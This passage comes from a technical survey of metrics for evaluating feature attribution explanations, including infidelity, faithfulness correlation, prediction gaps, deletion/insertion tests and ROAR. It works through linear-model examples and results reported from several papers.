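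The lowest possible infidelity is often above zero. Suppose that $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, and that the tester zeroes the first feature, the second, or both, with equal probability. The output falls by 1 each time. Only scores of 1 and 1 match the falls when a single feature is zeroed, but their sum predicts a fall of 2 when both are zeroed. The best attribution is $(2/3, 2/3)$, with an infidelity of 1/9. This error comes from the interaction between the features, which separate scores can't represent.

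Infidelity is a poor way to compare explanations of different models. Yeh and colleagues scored attributions for an ordinary MNIST network and for one trained adversarially to resist small input changes designed to fool it. The infidelity of the gradient-based scores fell from 2.42 for the first network to 0.36 for the second. But the attribution they had optimized for the metric also improved, from 0.46 to 0.06, which suggests that the second network was easier to describe with one number per pixel.

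### The experiments of Yeh and colleagues

Yeh and colleagues proposed two new perturbations and calculated the best attribution for each. Their "noisy baseline" replaces the whole input with a baseline plus Gaussian noise, so the result depends less on the exact baseline chosen. "Square removal" sets a randomly placed square of pixels to zero. They argue that removing scattered pixels loses little information, because neighboring pixels are similar, and that a square also respects the layout of the image. The squares measured up to 10 pixels a side on MNIST, up to 15 on CIFAR-10 (a set of small color photographs) and 10 to 30 on ImageNet.

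They averaged infidelity over 50 images. The results for square removal were as follows, with lower values better:

| Attribution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not run |
| Optimum for square removal | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The optimum scores best everywhere, as Yeh and colleagues say it should, since they built it to minimize infidelity. The size of its lead is more informative. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients has seven times the infidelity of the optimum, so it is a poor guide to how the model's output changes when a square of pixels is blacked out. When Yeh and colleagues switched to the perturbation that favors Shapley values, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity.

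Before computing infidelity, they also rescaled the attributions optimally, which removes the penalty for attributions that are all too large or too small by the same factor. In the two-feature example, this step would cut the gradient's infidelity under zeroing from 8 to about 0.99. The published values therefore depend more on the relative sizes of the attributions than on their absolute sizes.

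Applying SmoothGrad's averaging to the attributions usually lowered infidelity as well. On MNIST with the noisy baseline, it cut the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet with square removal, infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. Smoothing over too wide an area made infidelity rise again.

A user study with 16 people tested whether lower infidelity makes explanations more useful. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the image and another on the caption, and participants had to tell from an attribution which half the network was using. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimized infidelity, compared with 47% for the gradient, 50% for SmoothGrad and 53% for integrated gradients.

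Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that infidelity agrees with human judgment, but the evidence is weak. Each method received 32 answers, so the three existing methods differ by one correct answer each. The optimized attribution also had a large advantage because its perturbation removed either the left or the right half of the picture, which was the distinction people had to make. The study shows that an attribution works well when its perturbation matches the user's question, but it provides little evidence about whether infidelity under some other perturbation would predict usefulness.

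Another of their checks does not use a perturbation for scoring. They randomized the final layer of a ResNet-50 and compared the attributions before and after. The rank correlation, ignoring the signs of the scores, was 0.28 for the square-removal optimum and between 0.57 and 0.62 for the other methods. The optimized attribution therefore changed the most, but an attribution can respond to the final layer and still be wrong about what the network does.

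### Faithfulness correlation and sensitivity-n

Some metrics are less strict than infidelity: they use a correlation instead of a squared difference, so they test only whether larger predicted changes go with larger actual changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, removed features, recorded the drops in the predicted class's probability, and correlated them with the attribution scores.

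They acknowledge that removing a feature is not always meaningful for ordinary networks. The network they designed adds up its features, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input, so they could remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero. This avoids an artificial baseline. But those coefficients are also the network's explanation, and zeroing one cancels exactly the term it describes, which biases the test in the explanation's favor.

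Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, extended the idea to groups of features. They fix a group size, draw random groups $S$ of that size, set each group to a baseline, and calculate

$$\operatorname{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\bar S}, x'_S)\right),$$

where $x_{\bar S}$ are the features left alone and $x'_S$ are the baseline values of the rest. This is the version that usually goes by the name faithfulness correlation. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1. The tester has to choose both the baseline and the group size, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that sampling only some of the groups may give an inaccurate estimate.

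A correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores or, because every group has the same size, on any constant added to every score. The attributions $(4, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -3)$ therefore always have the same correlation, but their infidelity can differ. If the third feature has no effect on the model, the first attribution correctly gives it a score of zero, while the second wrongly indicates that it counts strongly against the prediction.

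*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) introduced an earlier metric, sensitivity-n, which varies the number of features removed together. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n exactly if, for every group of $n$ features, the scores add up to the fall in output when the group is set to zero. Few attributions can meet this condition, so in practice the metric is the correlation between the summed scores and the fall in output at each value of $n$. It tests whether individual scores are right when $n$ is small and whether the scores capture joint effects when $n$ is large. When the group contains all the features, the exact condition requires only that the scores add up to the total change in output.

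The exact condition can be impossible to meet at several subset sizes at once. To meet it for single features, each score must equal the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. To meet it for pairs as well, the drop from removing both features must equal the sum of their separate drops, which is false whenever the features interact. In the $x_1x_2$ example, removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. A correctly calculated attribution may therefore do well for small $n$ but badly for large $n$.

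### Prediction gaps

*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark of explanation methods, uses a pair of metrics called the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU). Both measure how far the model's output $f$ moves when some features change:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\right], \quad x' \text{ changes the top } K \text{ features},$$

$$\text{PGU} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(x) - f(x'')|\,\right], \quad x'' \text{ changes all the others}.$$

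A good attribution has a high PGI and a low PGU. Both metrics measure the size of the change in output, but like comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they use the attribution only to decide which features are in the top $K$. Unlike those two, they take the absolute change, so a perturbation that raises the output counts as much as one that lowers it.

The name of a metric does not specify how features are perturbed, so two papers can both report PGI but test their models with quite different perturbations. For tabular data, the tester usually adds random noise to the chosen features. *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2024) perturbs body key points in recordings of movement, and *In-Context Explainers* (2023) deletes words from text.

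When features are altered by adding noise, the score still depends on the width of the noise. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The model outputs 1 if $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so an explanation should rank $X_1$ first. But at the point $(2, 2)$, narrow noise in $X_1$ almost never carries the input past zero, and PGI is then zero whichever feature the explanation ranks first. Wider noise separates the two explanations, but more of the altered points fall outside the data. To choose a suitable width, the tester would need to know roughly where the model's decision changes, which is part of what the explanation was meant to reveal.

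### An explainer defined as the winner

Rawal and colleagues turn this dependence on the perturbation into a general objection. Consider any metric that changes an input in some set of ways, uses the attribution to predict the model's output each time, and adds up the errors:

$$\ell(\phi) = \sum_{x' \in N(x)} L\left(f(x'),\; f(x) + \phi^\top (x' - x)\right).$$

Here $N(x)$ is the set of altered inputs and $L$ is a measure of error. We can define an attribution method that returns, for each input, the $\phi$ that minimizes $\ell$. By construction, no other method can score better on this metric. We know this before running any experiment, so the method's top score can't be evidence that it explains the model better than other methods do.

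With squared error, $\ell$ is infidelity in different notation, and the new method is the regression solved above. Rawal and colleagues note that the choice of noise determines which explainer minimizes $\ell$. Gaussian noise gives LIME, noise whose width shrinks to zero gives the gradient, and weighted swaps between the feature values and their averages give Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values scored best on the loan test of Chen and colleagues for the same reason. Rawal and colleagues conclude that such metrics may simply favor particular explainers.

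They apply the argument to PGI as well, but it applies less well than they suggest, because PGI never uses an attribution to predict an output and so does not have the form of $\ell$. The construction still works if, for a given $K$, it perturbs every possible group of $K$ features and selects the group that changes the output most. A method that does this must have the highest PGI for that $K$, but it need not resemble LIME.

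Some attribution methods are built around a metric. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, its method selects the best features for a metric based on how easily small perturbations change the model's decision. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) describes DiffIG, a variant of integrated gradients that steers the path from baseline to image using predictors trained on its own evaluation score. DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off, and Kavak and Wachinger credit its performance to averaging over many paths.

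Rawal and colleagues also tested whether prediction gaps share the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP. They used models that base their decisions on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but behave differently on the synthetic inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so those methods rank a harmless "foil" feature as the most important. A good metric should score an explanation that ranks the protected feature first above one that ranks a foil first. PGI failed in 3 of 10 tests and PGU in 7 of 10. In one test on German credit records, PGI was 0.148 for the foil and 0.032 for the protected feature. Their own metric, AXE, which uses only real data points, passed all ten tests.

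These failures support the argument, but they don't show that prediction gaps always favor LIME and SHAP, since PGI was right in seven tests. Whether they count as failures also depends on what we want to know. If a model does use the foil on altered inputs, a metric computed on altered inputs measures that behavior accurately. The result becomes misleading when an auditor takes it to describe how the model treats real applicants.

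### Declaring the perturbation

This suggests a reply to Rawal and colleagues. Yeh and colleagues describe $I$ as representing "meaningful perturbations of interest", and their definition of infidelity doesn't assume that one distribution of $I$ is right for every purpose. Once the perturbation is specified, a tester can use infidelity to find, for example, which attribution best predicts the output when a single feature is set to zero. The answer $(2, 3)$ in the first example is then correct, and it's no objection that a formula can find it. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that "faithful" leaves open what an attribution is supposed to show about a model, and that a metric can give a definite result once someone specifies this.

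The reply is sound, but it limits what infidelity can show. A low infidelity means only that an attribution predicts the model's response to one kind of change, not that it is faithful in general. The gradient's infidelity of 8 under zeroing does not make it a bad explanation of small changes. Infidelity also becomes much less useful for choosing between methods. If everyone agrees on which changes the attribution should predict, the tester can calculate the best attribution directly when there are few enough features. The metric is then useful only for measuring how much accuracy a faster method loses.

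The choice of question also needs a justification, which the metric can't provide. Shanklin and colleagues work through the case of a bank that refuses a loan in the United States, where the law requires it to state the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

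Changing one factor at a time would rank those two factors first, which is more helpful to an applicant looking for an error to fix. But if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing just one leaves the penalty in place, and neither factor receives any credit. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notice justifies some choices, such as comparing the applicant with someone near the approval threshold, but does not settle how to treat joint effects. Shapley values would have the better infidelity score under one perturbation and single-factor changes under the other, so the bank would still have to decide which reasons to send.

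## How the removal operation decides which method scores best

The perturbation determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. Deletion and insertion depend on the removal operation in much the same way, even though they use only the order of the scores. We can prove this for a linear model.

### A linear model with three winners

Let $f(x) = a + \sum_i w_i x_i$. If a deletion test removes feature $i$ by replacing $x_i$ with a baseline value $b_i$, the output falls by

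$$c_i = w_i(x_i - b_i).$$

The fall is the same whichever features are already gone, because the features of a linear model don't interact. Suppose the test removes the $d$ features one at a time, and let $u_j$ be the feature it removes at step $j$. That feature is missing from $d-j+1$ of the outputs, so the deletion score is

$$D = f(x) - \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d-j+1)\,c_{u_j}.$$

The fall in output from removing the first feature counts $d$ times in the score, and the fall from removing the last counts once, so removing features in descending order of $c_i$ gives the lowest score. For a linear model, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give $c_i as the attribution when their baseline is $b$. Each of these methods therefore gets the best possible deletion score when its baseline matches the metric's, and may get a worse one when the baselines differ.

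For example, suppose the weights are $(4, 2, 1)$, the input is $(1, 3, 2)$ and $a = 0$, so the output is 12. A zero baseline gives the attribution $(4, 6, 2)$, which ranks the features 2, 1, 3. The baseline $(0, 2.5, -3)$ gives $(4, 1, 5)$, which ranks them 3, 1, 2. The gradient is $(4, 2, 1)$, which ranks them 1, 2, 3. We can score each ranking with three deletion tests. One sets removed features to zero, another sets them to their values in $(0, 2.5, -3)$, and the third lowers each by 1. Under zeroing, the ranking 2, 1, 3 produces the outputs 12, 6, 2 and 0, which average 5.

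| Removal operation in the metric | 2, 1, 3 (zero baseline) | 3, 1, 2 (other baseline) | 1, 2, 3 (gradient) | Average random ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Set to zero | **5** | 7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Set to (0, 2.5, −3) | 8 | **6** | 7.25 | 7 |
| Lower by 1 | 8.25 | 8.75 | **7.75** | 8.5 |

Lower scores are better, and each ranking scores best on the test that removes features the same way it does. When the removal methods differ, a ranking can score worse than chance. Under zeroing, the ranking 3, 1, 2 scores 7, the worst of the six possible orders, while a random ranking averages 6. The attribution behind this ranking still contains no error, because it gives exactly how far the output falls when each feature moves to its own baseline.

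Insertion doesn't break the tie, because with the same removal operation its score for a linear model is $I = f(x) + f(b) - D$ for every ranking, so it orders the attributions the same way deletion does. The two tests can favor different rankings only if the features interact, as in the earlier three-feature example, or if the tests replace features differently, as the original RISE tests did.

The result also holds for random replacements. A linear model's average output depends only on the average replacement value, so drawing absent features from the training data has the same effect as setting them to the dataset mean. Chen and colleagues' loan test is an example, so marginal Shapley values were bound to win it.

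### Zeros favor some methods and noise favors others

Picard and colleagues prove two results about linear models that name the winning methods. When the metric sets features to zero, they show, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the lowest possible deletion score. Three of these rank the features by $w_i x_i$ for the reason just given. For RISE, if the random masks leave each of the other features visible half the time, a feature's score is

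$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + w_i x_i\Big).$$

Only the last term differs between features, so the features are again ranked by $w_i x_i$. In the example above, the RISE scores would be 8, 9 and 7, which ranks feature 2 first, then 1, then 3.

Their other result concerns a metric that adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. Picard and colleagues state that the gradient method and SmoothGrad, which both return the weights $w$ for a linear model, have the lowest deletion score under this metric. As written, this is backwards. The noise averages one half, so adding it to feature $i$ raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average. Disturbing the features with the smallest weights first therefore keeps the average output lowest. In the example, the gradient's ranking scores 14.125, the worst possible, and its reverse scores 13.375. The proof reaches a sum that is largest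 when the largest weights come first, but treats that order as minimizing it.

The result holds if the noise lowers the features on average, for instance if it lies between −1 and 0. The last row of the table shows the same case without randomness. Noise centered on zero leaves a linear model's average output unchanged, so every ranking ties.

Ranking features by weight alone scores best when the metric shifts every feature by the same average amount. When the metric replaces features with a fixed value, the best ranking also depends on how far each feature is from that value. No single attribution can score best on both metrics for every input. The result for added noise doesn't predict what Picard and colleagues found, because their experiments replaced pixels with noise. For a linear model, replacing a feature with uniform noise between 0 and 1 is equivalent to using a baseline of 0.5,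 so the best ranking is by $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, not by the gradient.

### How much the rankings change on trained networks

A deep network has no such formula, so researchers have to run the comparison. Picard and colleagues used deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the ranking was unstable across eleven replacements. Some of the replacements scrambled the image's Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. They ran every attribution method at its default settings, so only the metric's removal operation changed between tests. The deletion ranking was just as unstable on a vision transformer, where they tried nine replacements. They warn that a tester could pick a replacement to favor a particular method.

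Blücher and colleagues counted the rankings. They compared six attribution methods and a random ranking on 100 ImageNet photographs, and varied three parts of the test:

- They filled the removed regions with the dataset's mean color, content from a random training image, a color from the image itself, a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, or a diffusion model.
- They cut each image into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 segments, and removed whole segments at a time.
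- They used two ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture but different training.

These choices make 40 setups. Removing the most important segments first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23.

The rank of integrated gradients depended on both the fill and the removal order. When the metric removed the most important segments first, integrated gradients beat layer-wise relevance propagation and the gradient method with fills from training images, but came last of the three with diffusion fills. When the metric removed the least important segments first, integrated gradients came last with fills from training images and first with diffusion fills.

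A shared removal operation can't explain this reversal, because none of the three methods uses training images or a diffusion model. Replacements also differ in how quickly they reduce the network's confidence in its original prediction. When the replacement content comes from another photograph, confidence drops sharply early on, regardless of the order in which features are removed, so a good ranking can score only slightly better than a random one. In the setups where confidence dropped fastest, the random ranking consistently beat established methods.

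The number of segments and the network also matter. Blücher and colleagues measured how well each choice predicted whether a setup's ranking would agree with the most common one. When the most important segments were removed first, the correlation was 0.57 for the number of segments, 0.57 for the replacement and 0.23 for the network. The five replacements have no natural order, and the paper reports the order that gave the highest correlation, which inflates the figure for the replacement. The network's training matters partly because it changes how the network responds to a replacement. One of the two ResNet-50s had been trained on heavily altered images and still recognized the right class when the mean color covered much of the photograph, while the standard version did not.

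The 17 and 23 rankings therefore show that the removal operation affects the result, but they don't show that a metric favors attribution methods that use the same removal operation. To test for that, an experimenter has to vary the operation in the attribution method as well as in the metric.

### A test of matched removal

Blücher and colleagues ran such a test with Shapley values, which work with any removal operation. They cut each image into 25 segments and calculated the segments' Shapley values with four of the five replacements, leaving out diffusion because of the computation it would need. They then scored each version with metrics that used the same four replacements. Their measure, the symmetric relevance gain, is the average output when the least important segments are removed first minus the average output when the most important are removed first. Higher is better, and a random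 ranking scores zero.

The table shows how far each version fell behind the Shapley values that matched the metric.

| Replacement in the metric | Shapley values with mean color | With training images | With image colors | With inpainting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean color | matched | 0.0010 | 0.0106 | 0.0435 |
| Training images | 0.0652 | matched | 0.0609 | 0.0724 |
| Image colors | 0.0066 | −0.0015 | matched | 0.0358 |
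| Inpainting | 0.0701 | 0.0476 | 0.0621 | matched |

The matched version scored best in three of the four rows and was 0.0015 behind in the other. When Blücher and colleagues removed only the most important segments first, it again scored best in three of four cases and was 0.0007 behind in the other. Using the metric's removal operation therefore helps, but by very different amounts. When the metric filled segments with a flat color, a mismatch worsened the score by at most 0.011 unless the Shapley values used inpainting. When the metric used training images or inpainting, every mismatch worsened the score by 0.048 to 0.072.

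To judge whether this is a lot, we can compare it with the gaps between different methods. With inpainting in the metric, the scores were:

| Attribution method | Score |
|---|---:|
| Shapley values, matched (inpainting) | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, worst mismatch (mean color) | 0.40 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 |
| Removing one segment at a time, matched (inpainting) | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.30 |
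| Gradient | 0.25 |
| Adding one segment to an empty image, matched (inpainting) | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

Even the worst mismatched Shapley values beat relevance propagation, the best method outside the Shapley family. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the choice of removal operation does not dominate these benchmarks. Their table further supports this by showing that using the same replacement as the metric is not enough to score best. Two simpler methods used the metric's own inpainting, one removing a single segment from the full image and the other adding a single segment to an empty one. Both scored lower than relevance propagation, which replaces nothing.

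The matched Shapley values led relevance propagation by only 0.12, and the worst mismatch lowered the score by 0.07, so a different fill could erase more than half of that lead.

All the Shapley values, whether or not their fill matches the metric's, are computed by covering some of the same 25 segments that the metric covers and recording the same network output. Changing the fill from inpainting to a mean color alters only one detail of this shared procedure. Relevance propagation instead scores individual pixels, and Blücher and colleagues then averaged those scores within each segment. To find out how much the shared procedure contributes to the Shapley values' lead, we would need a metric that doesn't cover segments, or at least one that divides the image differently.

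Another of their benchmarks weakens the reply further. It used diffusion fills, which none of the Shapley values were computed with, and measured the improvement over a random ranking when the most important segments are removed first. The Shapley values lost their clear lead, scoring 0.22 with training images and 0.20 with the mean color, compared with 0.21 for relevance propagation. The new fill may not be the only reason, because this measure also uses only one removal order and has a smaller range.

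### Searching for the ranking with the best score

An attribution method can share the metric's removal operation and also optimize the metric directly. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) treated explanation as a search for the sets of features with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness within a limited computing budget. They averaged the scores over sets of several sizes.

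Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, searched for whole rankings of words that maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They averaged both metrics over every step of the ranking and calculated them by deleting words outright. They explained a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences average 19 words, which can be put in about $10^{17}$ orders, too many to try. Zhou and Shah therefore used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings, in this case the best 100.

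The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for Shapley values, 0.481 for integrated gradients and 0.469 for occlusion. The gradient scored 0.218 and a random ranking 0.006. Occlusion did poorly even though it deletes words exactly as the metric does. It deletes only one word at a time, so it gives low scores to redundant words, such as "great", "superb" and "beautiful" in the same review.

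On other metrics, no method can score higher than occlusion. One of them is the rank correlation between words' scores and the fall in output when each word alone is deleted. Occlusion defines the score as that fall, so the correlation is always 1. Zhou and Shah also prove that occlusion is the best method when the metric counts how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The proof requires a model with two classes, like theirs. With more classes, the deletion that most lowers the original class's output may not be the one that puts another class above it.

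Zhou and Shah use these results to ask why, if a metric really measures the quality of an explanation, anyone should use a method other than the one that optimizes it. The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. A search might find rankings that exploit quirks of the metric or the model without explaining anything.

Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found little. The searched rankings did well on average on several other metrics and showed no strong evidence of exploiting the model. They were also competitive in tests where the right answer was known, which is the most persuasive of these results. The other metrics all delete words too, so good scores on them don't show that the rankings would score well under a different removal operation. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that deletion can create out-of-distribution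 inputs, and leave finding the best replacement to other work.

They also point out that, conversely, we can define a metric that ranks any given attribution method first, such as one that measures how close an attribution is to that method's output. Nobody would accept such a metric as evidence. Deletion has a better rationale because it measures something the model does, but the ranking of methods it produces can't be part of that rationale.

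### Ra-NEM, a method trained on its own test

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a neural network to produce attributions with high insertion and deletion scores. The network in their method, Ra-NEM, scores every pixel, and the classifier stays unchanged. Each training step keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, for a random $k$, replaces the rest, and adjusts the scoring network to raise the classifier's probability for the original class. The insertion score is the average of that probability over all values of $k$, so training on random values of $k$ raises the score directly. Because a pixel is either in the top $k$ or not, the selection has no usable gradient, so Ra-NEM calculates gradients from a smooth approximation of it.

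Møller and colleagues train Ra-NEM using black, a blur or random noise as the replacement. For the final evaluation, they follow the original RISE tests, with a blurred image for insertion and black pixels for deletion. The final score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Ra-NEM was therefore trained with both of the replacements used in its evaluation, although on different photographs (10,000 for training and another 1,000 for testing).

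The comparison used three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and the older VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT) as classifiers. NEMt is an earlier relative of Ra-NEM, and the information bottleneck and smooth pixel mask methods are based on occlusion. Higher scores are better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ra-NEM | **0.607** | **0.468** | 0.395 | **0.506** |
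| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | **0.532** | 0.336 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | not run |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Smooth pixel mask | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and had the highest average, 0.494. Møller and colleagues do not claim that two of these wins, over RISE on ResNet-50 and over integrated gradients on ViT, are statistically significant.

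On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.137 behind RISE, even though it was trained on the metric. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM produces an attribution in a single pass, without checking it against the classifier's output for that image, and sometimes highlights the wrong area. They also think that the smooth heat maps of RISE and similar methods suit VGG16. If they are right, the fifth place shows a limit of the trained network, which failed to find feature rankings that score better on those images.

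Møller and colleagues know that removal metrics are sensitive to the choice of replacement, the number of steps and the order of removal. They argue that their results still generalize because they score with two different replacements, train with three, and draw $k$ at random so that the method isn't tuned to a fixed number of steps.

One of their experiments supports this better than the defense does. They trained versions of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with a single replacement each. The version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the usual blur-and-black test, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three replacements. It still beat every competitor, although its training included neither blur nor black. As with the Shapley values, the exact fill seems to matter less than the wider procedure of hiding pixels and reading the class probability, which this version of Ra-NEM still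 shares with the test.

Their other check is less informative. They rescored three methods on ConvNeXt, using noise, black or blur as the fill in both the insertion and the deletion test. Ra-NEM came first, RISE second and integrated gradients third with every fill, but Ra-NEM had trained with all three. The order of RISE and integrated gradients also depends on the protocol. Integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253 when insertion used blur and deletion used black, but RISE won by 0.267 to 0.191 when both tests used black.

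Ra-NEM also did well on measures that replace no pixels. Its attributions changed less than any other method's when the experimenters added slight noise to the image, and changed almost completely when they randomized the classifier's weights. So the attributions are stable and depend on the classifier, but they may still rank the pixels incorrectly.

### A second trained method and a change of protocol

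In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) also train a network directly on deletion and insertion. Their method, AHA, minimizes a smooth approximation of the deletion score minus the insertion score. It can then refine its attribution for a new image by taking a few more optimization steps on the same objective.

Comparing AHA with TIS and MDA helps show the effect of the metric. TIS measures how a vision transformer's output changes when some of its tokens are dropped, so it never replaces a pixel. MDA optimizes the deletion and insertion scores separately for each image, which takes about 14 seconds. The table gives results for one vision transformer under three protocols, and higher is better in all of them.

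| Method | Insertion minus deletion, 50,000 images, average of black, gray and blur | Insertion minus deletion, 5,000 images, MDA's own protocol | ROAD, same 5,000 images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| AHA after three refinement steps | 0.527 | 0.756 | not reported |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 | 0.498 |

On the full image set, AHA beat TIS only after refinement, which optimizes the score on the images being tested. Without refinement, TIS did better, even though it uses none of the metric's replacements for removed features and was not trained on the metric. This is good evidence that a method can score well without matching the test.

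The other columns show that the protocol can change which method scores better. MDA's developers recommend black pixels for deletion and a blur adapted to each image for insertion, and they test on 5,000 images that the classifier recognizes with high confidence. Under that protocol, MDA beat TIS by 0.059. On the full set, MDA lost to TIS with black, gray and blurred replacements. The change of images may explain part of this reversal.

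ROAD uses the same 5,000 images but fills removed regions with a noisy interpolation of their surroundings. AHA still came first, but its lead over TIS shrank from 0.151 to 0.012. MDA, which optimizes deletion and insertion image by image, dropped from ahead of TIS to behind it. The two measures may have different scales, so the size of the fall in AHA's lead is only a rough guide, but the change in order doesn't depend on scale.

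Schinagl and colleagues describe deletion and insertion as proxies that are sensitive to the reference image and the way pixels are removed. They warn that if AHA ranked individual pixels during training, it could learn to exploit fine-grained artifacts that target the classifier's weaknesses. They therefore rank the squares of a grid whose size and position change at random, and penalize isolated peaks in the heat map. These precautions make sense only if some attributions with excellent scores are bad explanations.

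They also tested AHA on a case where they had planted the feature it should find. They retrained the transformer for one epoch on ImageNet with a small white circle added to every training photograph of sunglasses, after which it recognized sunglasses with circles 100% of the time. AHA had trained only on the original transformer, with no circles in the images. Its initial heat map highlighted the usual features of the class, but as it refined the map against the retrained transformer, the highlighted area moved to the circle. Optimizing the score therefore led to the right feature in this case. However, the circle was small, compact and decisive on its own, and removal tests detect such features most easily.

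## Retraining the model on altered data: ROAR and the methods that followed

Most of the removal tests described so far give altered inputs to a network that was not trained on anything like them, so missingness bias can affect the scores. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this mismatch by training a new network on images altered in the same way as the test images. They call the procedure ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

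An experiment with random pixels shows why the ROAR researchers thought retraining was necessary. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean color. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.7% of the intact images correctly but only 0.5% of the altered ones. ResNet-50s trained on photographs altered in the same way classified 63.5% of the altered images correctly. Most of the information needed for classification evidently remained, so the first network failed largely because the altered images differed from those it was trained on.

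### How ROAR works and what it found

For one attribution method, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, and rank the pixels of each image.
3. In every image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the mean of each color channel. Keep the labels.
4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training set, starting from random weights.
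5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other shares, training several networks each time to average out chance differences.

A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. The mean color now appears throughout the training images, so the new network can learn that it carries no information.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), erasing the top-ranked 10% to 90% of the pixels in each image. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and erases the rest. Together the two tests required 540 altered datasets, and they trained five ResNet-50s on each, 2,700 networks in all.

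The table shows the new networks' accuracy after 90% of the pixels were erased. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradients instead of the gradients themselves, and VarGrad computes the variance of those gradients.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
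|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No pixels erased | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 69.8% | 64.5% | 82.9% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
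| VarGrad on the gradient | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

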